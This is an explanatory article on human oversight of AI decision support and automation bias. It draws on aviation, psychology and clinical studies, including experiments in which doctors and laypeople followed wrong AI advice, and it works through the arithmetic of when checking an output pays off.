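# Human oversight and automation bias in high-stakes decisions supported by AI

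## What human oversight of AI advice is and which errors it should catch

Human oversight means that people monitor, correct, override or stop an automated system. Organisations rely on it when software produces a diagnosis, risk score, legal argument or plan of action that a person has to check before it affects a patient, a defendant or somebody claiming benefits. European Union law requires it for high-risk AI. Psychologists and engineers began studying how well people oversee automated systems long before today's AI, first in process plants and aircraft. They found that people often accept wrong machine output when the evidence against it is in plain view, and sometimes reject output that is right.

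Definitions of human oversight vary in strictness. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence what the system does or the effects of its actions. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors the EU institutions' use of personal data, is stricter and counts oversight as "meaningful" only if it improves the quality of the decisions. A person who signs every output without reading it may formally meet the first definition but certainly fails the second.

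### A doctor, a diagnosis and three ways to oversee it

In a hypothetical case, a 52-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with shortness of breath, chest pain and a mild fever. The hospital uses a reasoning system, which is software that works through a problem in steps and gives a conclusion, often with a written justification. Most such systems today are built on large language models. The system diagnoses pneumonia and accurately cites the fever, a cough, a faint shadow on the X-ray and a raised white-cell count. Its justification omits a nurse's note in the same record about a swollen left calf and a long flight the week before, which point to a blood clot in the lung. The doctor is the reviewer because she can accept, change or reject the diagnosis before it takes effect.

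Here nothing happens until the doctor approves each decision, which people often call having a human in the loop. The hospital could instead let the system order routine tests and treatment while a senior doctor watches current cases on a screen and steps in when one looks wrong (a human on the loop). Or a committee could set rules beforehand, such as not sending any patient with chest pain home on the system's output alone, and review a sample of closed cases every month to see how the diagnoses turned out. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) sorts oversight by whether it takes place at design time, run time or inspection time. Approving and watching both happen at run time, while the committee sets rules before run time and reviews cases after it.

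People in these positions can catch different errors. The doctor at the bedside can still save this patient, but she is unlikely to notice that the system misses clots more often in patients with a fever, because she may see only a few such patients a year. An auditor with a thousand records can find that pattern, but too late to help the man with the swollen calf. EDPS concentrates on real-time oversight because a person can then still intervene before the output takes effect. The level of oversight needed depends on the stakes. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026), where ADM means automated decision-making, recommends more formal and robust oversight for high-risk uses and allows lighter approaches elsewhere.

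### Names for the errors

Suppose the doctor accepts "pneumonia", prescribes an antibiotic and sends the man home. She has made a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice from the machine. Suppose the system also screens prescriptions but fails to warn her that the man's record lists an allergy to this antibiotic. If she prescribes the drug because she saw no warning, she has made an omission error, which means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A good check has to catch both kinds of error without changing correct outputs to wrong ones.

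Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. In this case it means reading the paragraph and skipping the nurse's note, and it can lead to either error. Psychologists first studied it in people using older machines. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that it also occurs in AI-assisted tasks, including medical diagnosis, and that its size seems to vary by task, interface and accountability.

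Complacency means that people gradually monitor a system less because it has usually been right. For example, a doctor might stop opening nurses' notes after the system has made three hundred correct diagnoses. Complacency overlaps with automation bias. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational for people to turn their attention to other work when a system is reliable, and that this can become what psychologists call "learned carelessness" after a long period without bad consequences.

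Over-reliance and under-reliance describe results. A reviewer over-relies when she accepts machine output that is wrong, and under-relies when she rejects output that is right. If the system had correctly reported a blood clot and the doctor had dismissed it because she was tired of its false warnings, the patient would have been just as badly off.

Automation bias does not always lead to an error. A doctor who signs off on a correct AI diagnosis without looking at the record shows automation bias but makes no error. Doctors can also over-rely on AI without any lapse of attention, if they read the whole record, consider it carefully and still agree with a wrong diagnosis. A hospital therefore cannot tell from an error count alone whether its doctors have stopped looking or the cases are hard, and these problems call for different remedies.

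### From control rooms to cockpits

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of the problem, describes process plants where designers had automated normal running and kept a human operator for whatever went wrong. Bainbridge, a psychologist, observed that a designer who regards people as unreliable still leaves them the tasks that the designer cannot work out how to automate. These tend to be the hard ones, and automation makes operators less able to do them, because manual skill decays without practice and knowledge of how the process behaves develops only through use and feedback. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but a monitor who has to step in suddenly has no such time. Bainbridge also suspected that the first generation of monitors was relying on skills learned in manual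 work, which their successors would never acquire.

Monitoring is no easier, because people cannot stay attentive when very little happens. Bainbridge cited laboratory work from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour in those conditions. Keeping a log does not solve this, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer is there because it decides better than the operator, the operator also has no clear standard for judging its decisions, and Bainbridge called judging them "an impossible task". The doctor's position is less extreme, since she can examine the patient and has her own training. It becomes more like the plant operator's as she makes fewer diagnoses herself and the system handles cases that she could not have solved.

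In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse of automation as over-reliance, which leads to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. They defined disuse as the neglect of automation that would have helped, and said false alarms were a common cause. Suppose a condition affects one patient in a thousand, and an alarm detects every case but also goes off for 5% of healthy patients. Among a thousand patients, there will be about 51 alarms, of which about 50 are false. A doctor who learns to ignore that alarm is responding sensibly, but she will miss the one patient who has the condition. Their third term, abuse, refers to designers and managers automating a function without regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's job becomes a by-product of the automation. This is close to Bainbridge's complaint, and they thought it encouraged both misuse and disuse.

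In *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024), the French data protection authority, CNIL, warns that reviewers may blindly accept a system's suggestions or reject them on principle. It adds that human intervention can make a system's results worse.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured these errors in an experiment published in 1999. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while pressing a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge went into its red zone. There were 100 of these events in all. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do, and the other half had only the map and gauges. The experimenters told the aided group that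 the aid could fail but that the map and gauges were always accurate. They had the aid stay silent on six events and give a wrong instruction on six others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, about 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. This is the strongest comparison in the study, because the events were identical and only the aid differed. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, about 65%, even though accurate instruments were on the same screen. One student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The 65% figure has no comparison group, because students without the aid received no wrong instructions.

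The aid still helped, as students with it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without. But the aid alone was right on 88 of the 100, so the students' checking added less than one correct response. Three rates explain why. The machine error rate (e), the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, was 12%, if silence counts as an output. The detection rate (d), the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, was about 47%, or 5.6 errors out of 12. The false override rate (f), the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes, was about 6%, though in this task it also covers correct prompts that a student failed to act on. Across the 88 events the aid got right, that meant about five correct responses lost, nearly as many as the students gained by catching errors.

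Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives little reason to think that airline crews do better than students pressing buttons. During a simulated flight, the warning system announced an engine fire that did not exist. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

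### When the advice is an argument

A cockpit prompt gives one event and one action, and the user can check it within a second against the gauge next to it. A risk score is a single number, which a reviewer can compare with outcomes over the months. The paragraph under "pneumonia" contains many claims about the patient and about medicine, ordered so that each seems to follow from the one before. To check it, the doctor has to go back to the record and look for what is missing. She has no gauges that are always right, as the students did, and if she is busy, the system's summary may be most of what she knows about the patient.

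There is a real gain in this. Bainbridge argued that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to reach them by methods, and at a rate, that the person can follow. Otherwise an operator who disagrees cannot trace back through the sequence to see where the disagreement begins. A written justification seems to offer just that. The doctor can look at the claim about the X-ray and open the X-ray, which no bare score would let her do. (Whether the written steps match the way the model really arrived at its answer is a separate matter.)

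But true statements can add up to a false conclusion, as they do here. A reviewer who checks each sentence will find nothing wrong, because the error is the omission of the calf and the flight. Reading the argument first also affects what the doctor notices afterwards. Sterz and colleagues describe this as anchoring, in which people who have seen a system's judgment become selectively aware of information that agrees with it. The effect can extend beyond the task. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which people wrote with the help of a chatbot, and the opinions they expressed and held both shifted towards the ones it suggested.

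Coherence can also make a flawed output seem more credible than it is. EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for patients described in short vignettes. The clinicians chose the right treatment significantly less often when a wrong machine recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. Those explanations came from earlier software and were far less detailed than the page of reasoning a current model can produce, so the result suggests that fluent arguments may mislead reviewers but does not establish how much. It is still evidence against the common assumption that giving reviewers reasons always improves their judgment.

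### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues see reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They identify four conditions for achieving this and call an overseer effective only if all four hold.

Causal power means that the overseer can change what the system does or the outcome. An overseer has none if their only means of intervening is a broken stop button or an objection form that nobody reads. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

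Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it. The doctor lacks it if her screen shows the system's summary but hides the nurse's note. Judges and police officers in the Basque Country reportedly lacked it too. According to EDPS, many had too little training to interpret a tool that scores the risk of severe partner violence, and some followed its scores without critical evaluation. Epistemic access also takes time. Faas and colleagues gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, which is under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

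An overseer has self-control if she can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Intoxication or severe lack of sleep takes it away, and boredom can too. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander. In a similar case in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. US accident investigators criticised both the driver's distraction and Uber's failure to build a system that made sure she was paying attention.

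Finally, the overseer needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who supervises university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Ordinary incentives can do similar damage without malice. Between 2016 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. A hospital that judges its doctors by patients per hour gives them the same incentive to skip proper review.

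On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. An organisation that withholds any of them from an overseer has appointed someone to take the blame for harm they could not have prevented. Overseers seem to sense this. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had one.

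Sterz and colleagues deliberately keep words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" vague in their conditions, because a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different amounts of knowledge and control. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. A hospital can therefore use the list to identify what its oversight lacks, but it would still need to measure the detection rate. The EDPS's version of the list replaces self-control with "agency", explained as being able to override the system when appropriate. This largely repeats the condition about causal power and drops the one about attention, which matters because a doctor at the end of a night shift may have full authority to override the system but be too tired to notice that she should.

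## Why competent people accept wrong machine answers

Tiredness explains some missed errors, but alert and well-trained people accept wrong machine answers too. They do so for several reasons. The signed form looks the same in each case, but an organisation's own records often contain clues to the reason.

### A good track record

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias. Researchers had mostly treated these as separate problems, but Parasuraman and Manzey explained both largely by where people direct their attention. Complacency appears when someone has several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A doctor who stops opening the nurses' notes after an AI has made three hundred correct diagnoses probably has other patients waiting, and she can skip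 the notes without anybody noticing. The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

A reviewer's impression of the system's track record also becomes less reliable as she checks less. Suppose 2% of the diagnoses are wrong, and she checks one in ten and finds 60% of the errors in those. About six of every 300 diagnoses will be wrong, but there is a 70% chance that she will find none of them. If she finds none, and doesn't hear about the outcomes some other way, she will honestly report that she has never seen the system make an error. One of the 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) commented that people lose their suspicion of generative AI over time because it is nearly accurate. This is an opinion and not a measurement, but the example above shows how it could happen.

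The most useful sign of complacency in a workplace is how often reviewers open the underlying record before they approve. If they open it for a smaller share of cases each month while the mix of cases stays the same, complacency is a likely explanation, especially if the drop is steepest on busy days. Time per case is a weaker sign because people also get faster with practice.

### Anchoring on the first answer

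Researchers often measure anchoring, the pull of an answer already seen, with the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moved towards the advice as a share of how far they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final answer − own first answer) / (advice − own first answer)

If a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, she has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had stayed at 40% and 1 if she had moved to 60%.

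In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to make numerical estimates alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's figure shown to them. The AI's figure influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own earlier one. Giving good, independent advice about half the weight is roughly what a rational person would do, but an expert who does so out of habit will also move halfway towards a figure that is badly wrong. A doctor who reads an AI's suggestion of "pneumonia" before thinking about the patient has no initial diagnosis of her own to compare it with.

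An organisation can check for anchoring by having some reviewers judge a sample of cases without seeing the machine's output, while their colleagues judge the same cases with it. If the first group's answers are spread out and the second group's cluster around the output, even where it was wrong, the output is probably acting as an anchor.

### The cost of checking, and attitudes to AI

Accepting an output often takes one click, while rejecting it means finding and typing in the right answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether this difference matters with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure attributed to an AI, and had to mark the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had actually prepared the figures themselves and knew which were wrong.

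Beck and colleagues varied three things at random. Some workers had to enter the correct figure when they marked one as incorrect, and others did not. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Half the workers could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%. Only the last seven tables were scored, and four of them came with a wrong figure.

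Workers who had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one of the AI's figures rejected fewer of them. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66% for the others, a difference that disappeared in the full statistical model). The extra step made people more reluctant to reject any figure, right or wrong. That reluctance would do harm where missing an error is the worse mistake, as in the emergency department, where a missed clot matters much more than an unnecessary scan. A manager can look for this effect by counting the steps needed to accept and to reject, and by checking whether overrides fell after somebody added a compulsory field to the rejection form.

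The first three figures made no difference to how workers treated the rest. This is some evidence against the idea that people quickly form a fixed impression of a system, though three screens are very different from months of good results. The bonus made no difference either. Beck and colleagues suggest that it was too small or seemed out of reach, or that the workers were already doing their best. The errors they missed fit the last explanation, because people accept wrong figures when they don't know enough to refute them, and higher pay does not quickly change that. The workers caught 82% of the errors that involved a misspelt or invented number and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules.

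Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate, even after Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. The survey covered fewer than half the workers, and the researchers could not assign attitudes at random.

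Sceptics may not do better everywhere, because more than half of the scored figures were wrong, which favours people inclined to reject them. Suppose a sceptic corrects 70% of wrong figures but makes 10% of right ones wrong, while an enthusiast corrects 60% and makes 5% wrong. If four figures in seven are wrong to begin with, the sceptic ends up with 79% right and the enthusiast with 75%. If only 2% are wrong, the enthusiast ends up with 94% right and the sceptic with 90%, although the sceptic still catches more errors.

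A workplace can detect such differences by randomly assigning cases to reviewers for a few weeks and comparing how often each reviewer overrides the system. Pilots need particular care because they tend to attract volunteers who already like the technology. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) warns that the risk is greatest where the people most eager to use AI are also the least likely to question it.

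### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School ran three preregistered experiments for *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. The experiments covered 1,372 participants and 9,593 answers. Participants worked on seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

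Participants with AI access could ask a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as often as they liked, and could ignore its answers. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, each time with a short justification. The table shows the percentage of puzzles people answered correctly. For the second experiment, the chatbot columns include only people who used it at least twice.

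| Experiment and condition | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no time limit | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| 2: no time limit | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 |
| 2: 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 |
| 3: no reward or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| 3: reward and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

In the first experiment, with 359 people, accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by about 15 when it was wrong. People consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77 out of 100, against 65 without it), and their confidence did not reliably fall when they had received more wrong answers.

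Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across the three experiments, they classify 73% of the cases in which someone consulted a wrong chatbot as surrender, because the person gave the chatbot's answer. But this infers what people were thinking from their answers, so someone who worked through the puzzle and made the same mistake would also count as having surrendered. That must have happened quite often, since people without a chatbot got more than half the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. The fall of 15 points is therefore better evidence of harm than the 80% who followed wrong answers. It is an average over all the puzzles, including those people answered without asking the chatbot, so the harm to people who did ask was probably larger.

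The second experiment, with 485 people, tested time pressure. A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle did not make people consult the chatbot more, and they followed its wrong answers about as often (72% of the time, compared with 75% before). But they became much worse at solving puzzles themselves. Correct chatbot answers largely made up for this, while people who relied on wrong ones had little ability of their own to compensate. Part of the drop came from unfinished puzzles, which Shaw and Nave counted as wrong.

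Rosbach and colleagues found that their pathologists relied more on the AI's figure under time pressure. They did not abandon correct estimates for wrong ones more often, but when they did, their errors were larger. Time pressure may affect estimates differently from puzzles with one right answer. On the puzzles, the time limit lowered accuracy with and without the chatbot, but wrong answers from the chatbot did not lower accuracy any more than they did without the limit (20.5 points compared with working alone, against 26.5 without the limit). A hospital can look for an effect of time pressure by comparing how often doctors override the system on similar cases in busy and quiet hours. If they override it in the morning but almost never at the end of a shift, differences between patients are unlikely to be the reason.

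In the third experiment, with 450 people, half the participants earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group. Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce surrender without eliminating it. The rejection rates support this, but accuracy improved even more among people working without the chatbot. Compared with working alone, getting a wrong answer from the chatbot lowered accuracy by about 12 points without incentives and feedback and about 19 points with them, though the figures for working alone are less certain because they rest on one puzzle per person. Participants with incentives and feedback therefore did better in every condition, but there is no sign that wrong answers reduced their accuracy any less.

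Participants received the reward and feedback together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Beck and colleagues' bonus, which came without feedback, had no effect, and this may mean that feedback was mainly responsible for the result. If so, that is a problem for professions in which people learn late whether they were right. A doctor who sends home a man with a blood clot may not learn of the mistake for days, if at all.

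Shaw and Nave acknowledge that their study used short puzzles rather than professional work, and that it took place in a laboratory in a single session. Attali and Bar-Hillel (2020), in *The false allure of fast lures*, had earlier questioned whether the Cognitive Reflection Test requires anything beyond what ordinary maths problems do. Unlike a doctor, who has training, a patient to examine and a professional licence to lose, the participants had only their own reasoning. It was sensible of them to trust the chatbot, which normally does well on well-known puzzles and failed here because of instructions they could not see.

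Other differences could make professionals more vulnerable. The participants had not seen months of good results that could dull their attention, and they had to ask for the answer, whereas a reviewer usually finds it already on the screen. The percentages therefore should not be applied to a hospital or a court. The experiments show that having access to a wrong answer can leave people worse off than having no answer, and that they may not notice.

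### Confident wording and self-doubt

Human experts hesitate, qualify what they say and sometimes admit that they don't know, which gives the people consulting them clues about when to be careful. Shaw says in the Wharton Executive Education article that AI "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt" and rarely says that a subject is outside its expertise. This is a plausible explanation for the results, but the three experiments did not compare confident with hesitant wording, so they cannot show how much of the effect came from the wording.

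Confident answers may also make reviewers less willing to admit that they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*, according to a Hungarian news report, *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* (PCWPlus, 2026). People could answer "I don't know". *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 44% did so without AI advice and only 3% with it, and that accuracy fell from 27% to 9% with the advice. Paying people for accuracy helped only partly.

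The AI was designed to be wrong on almost every question, so we don't know whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right. The questions were also about film costumes, a subject in which few people have any expertise. But the result matters for oversight because doctors order another test or call a colleague when they recognize that they don't know. If referrals and requests for more information drop after a hospital introduces a reasoning system, and patients do no better, the doctors may have become too sure. Another sign is a reviewer's note that repeats the system's phrases.

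People also tend to go along with automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, as Lee and Moray found in 1992 work cited by Rosbach and colleagues. Among the 28 pathologists, those who were more experienced or more confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI, while those who felt more confident when using the AI relied on it more. Asking reviewers how sure they are of their final decisions is therefore a poor test, because their confidence may come from the AI.

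Studies are more informative when they record a person's first judgment before showing the machine's answer, because they can then show who abandons a correct one. Competent people may abandon correct judgments mainly outside their specialty, as when a heart specialist reads a brain scan. Deferring is reasonable if the machine is better at the task, but harmful when reviewers underrate their own ability. Shaw and Nave found that wrong answers had less effect on people who scored higher on a short intelligence test or enjoyed demanding thinking, and more effect on those who trusted AI more.

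### When skipping the check is rational

A reviewer may also skip a check because it is not worth her while. Checking pays when

chance of error × chance that checking finds it × loss from the error > cost of checking

The first two factors are the machine error rate (e) and the detection rate (d). Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong, checking finds 60% of the errors, each uncorrected error costs €10,000 and a check costs €20 in time and effort. The expected benefit of a check is 0.02 × 0.6 × 10,000 = €120, six times its cost, so the organisation should want every output checked.

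If the reviewer bears only 5% of the loss, perhaps as damage to her reputation, and the patient and the hospital bear the rest, her expected benefit from a check is €6. If she also bears the full €20 cost of checking, because it makes her miss a target or stay late, she loses an average of €14 per check. With these figures, the organisation gains from checking whenever the machine is wrong more than about 0.33% of the time, but the reviewer gains only above about 6.7%. A fairly good system is likely to fall between those two rates, where their interests conflict. As the machine improves, the reviewer stops checking long before the organisation would want her to.

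Mackowiak, an economist at the European Central Bank, and a co-author modeled similar gaps. They assumed that people can process only a limited amount of information. In their model, people are unprepared for some unlikely events, and under certain conditions society would be better off if they thought harder about those events.

The calculation leaves out the right answers that a reviewer wrongly changes. If she changes 1% of them and each mistake also costs €10,000, the expected harm is €98 per check. This reduces the benefit to €22, barely more than the cost of the check. A reviewer who suspects that her second-guessing does no good may therefore be right, even from the hospital's point of view.

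Whether skipping a check counts as "bias" depends on the standard applied, because a bias is a systematic departure from some standard. Skipping the check is a mistake when judged by the patient's interests but correct when judged by what the reviewer stands to gain and lose. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best choice.

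The effort of checking does not fully explain why people accept wrong answers. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how often people in a flight simulation should look at an automated task, given the effort of looking and the harm of missing something. People whose automation had been constantly and highly reliable divided their attention less efficiently than they could have. This suggests that some complacency is a mistake even after allowing for the effort of checking, provided that the model weighs effort and harm correctly. The students in Skitka's flight experiment also followed most of the wrong instructions, although checking took little more than a glance.

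"Automation bias" is a usable name for reviewers' tendency to accept wrong machine answers, but it doesn't prove that they reason badly. An organisation can investigate the cause by making a check easier, for example by putting the nurse's note next to the diagnosis. If doctors then start catching the clot, the effort of looking was probably the obstacle. If they still overlook the note, the problem is more likely attention. If they read it and still agree with "pneumonia", they may be anchored on the machine's diagnosis or may not know that a swollen calf can be a sign of a clot. But warning a doctor about bias gives her no reason to do a check that costs her €20 and gains her only €6.

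## How often doctors follow wrong AI advice

Most controlled experiments on high-stakes AI advice come from medicine, where researchers can give doctors cases with a known right answer and choose which ones include wrong advice. The main figures reported for how often doctors follow wrong advice range from 7% to about 80%, largely because the researchers counted different things.

Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed the earlier evidence in 2012, and 74 of the 13,821 papers they found met their criteria. Most of the research showed that decision support improved performance overall, but the studies often overlooked the new errors that the software introduced. According to *Automation bias* (2026), a summary of the review published by Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care, wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision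 by 26%. This is a relative increase, so doctors who would otherwise get 30% of cases wrong would get about 38% wrong with bad advice. These studies all predate today's reasoning systems.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues later found much larger effects in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard classification that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system but the researchers had chosen themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

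The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports how experienced each group was.

| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
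| 5 very experienced | nearly 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Not every wrong category was copied from the AI, since a radiologist could reject its suggestion and still choose incorrectly. But the inexperienced group was especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high, and following them can lead to unnecessary tests. This group also rated the AI's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch said the team had expected an effect on less experienced readers but was surprised to see one in experts.

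Because 28 of the 40 suggestions were right, a person who copied all of them would have scored 70%. The inexperienced radiologists scored about 62% and the very experienced about 71%. The inexperienced radiologists would have done better by copying every suggestion, because they corrected few of the wrong ones and changed about a fifth of the right ones.

The radiologists never read these images without suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how accurate they would have been alone. The wrong and right suggestions also appeared on different images. If the images with wrong suggestions were harder, the radiologists would have been less accurate on them even without wrong suggestions.

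A smaller study by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues does have that baseline. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes how ten readers interpreted mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The tool's errors were its own, but the researchers had picked the 60 cases so that it was wrong on 28, missing 14 cancers and flagging 14 normal mammograms. The readers made omission errors on the cancers it missed, where their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI.

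False alarms had no such effect. Readers cleared 39% of the normal mammograms that the AI had flagged, compared with 21% when they read alone. On one of these images, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when reading alone, but only two did so with the AI, which had scored its own marks at 35 or less out of 100. The low scores may have reassured them. But both changes would also have appeared if readers had simply become less willing to call women back in the second round. Eye-tracking somewhat supports the idea that readers relied on the AI, because they looked at slightly fewer spots per second on the cancers it missed (0.44, compared with 0.47 alone). That difference is very small compared with the 32-point fall, so how readers judged what they saw may have mattered more than where they looked.

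In some tasks, doctors act on false alarms. In an earlier experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, false alerts led participants to wrongly withhold safe medicines 56.9% more often than they did without software. They also missed 28.7% more genuine prescribing errors when the software was wrong. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot in seconds, but a prescriber who doubts an alert has to know or look up why the drug is safe. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice also led to worse results than no advice.

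### Physicians with a chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran between June and August 2025 to test whether doctors do better when the advice is written text and they can choose whether to consult it. The 44 physicians, all from Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual sources. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For 22 physicians, chosen at random, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. The other 22 received unaltered recommendations.

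Three physicians scored the participants' diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against them, and their proposed next steps, without knowing which group each participant was in. The group that received sound advice averaged 84.9%, and the group whose advice contained errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with sound advice and 76.1% of the time with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

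These averages appear to cover all six cases, although only three had wrong advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the average loss on the cases with wrong advice was twice as large, about 28 points on the overall score and 37 on the leading diagnosis. The loss was probably larger still among physicians who read the wrong advice.

No group worked without ChatGPT, so part of this loss may come from not receiving correct advice. Suppose a physician would score 70 alone, 90 with a correct recommendation and 60 with a wrong one. The trial would show a difference of 30 points, but the wrong recommendation would have lowered the physician's own score by only 10. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, adds that every physician in the trial had been trained. The trial therefore shows that training did not prevent the errors, but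 it cannot show whether training reduced them.

Doctors can also be misled by wrong advice they believe comes from a person. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels. A reasoning system may therefore expose a weakness that doctors already have, but it can advise on every patient, which few senior colleagues could do.

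### Right judgments that experts gave up

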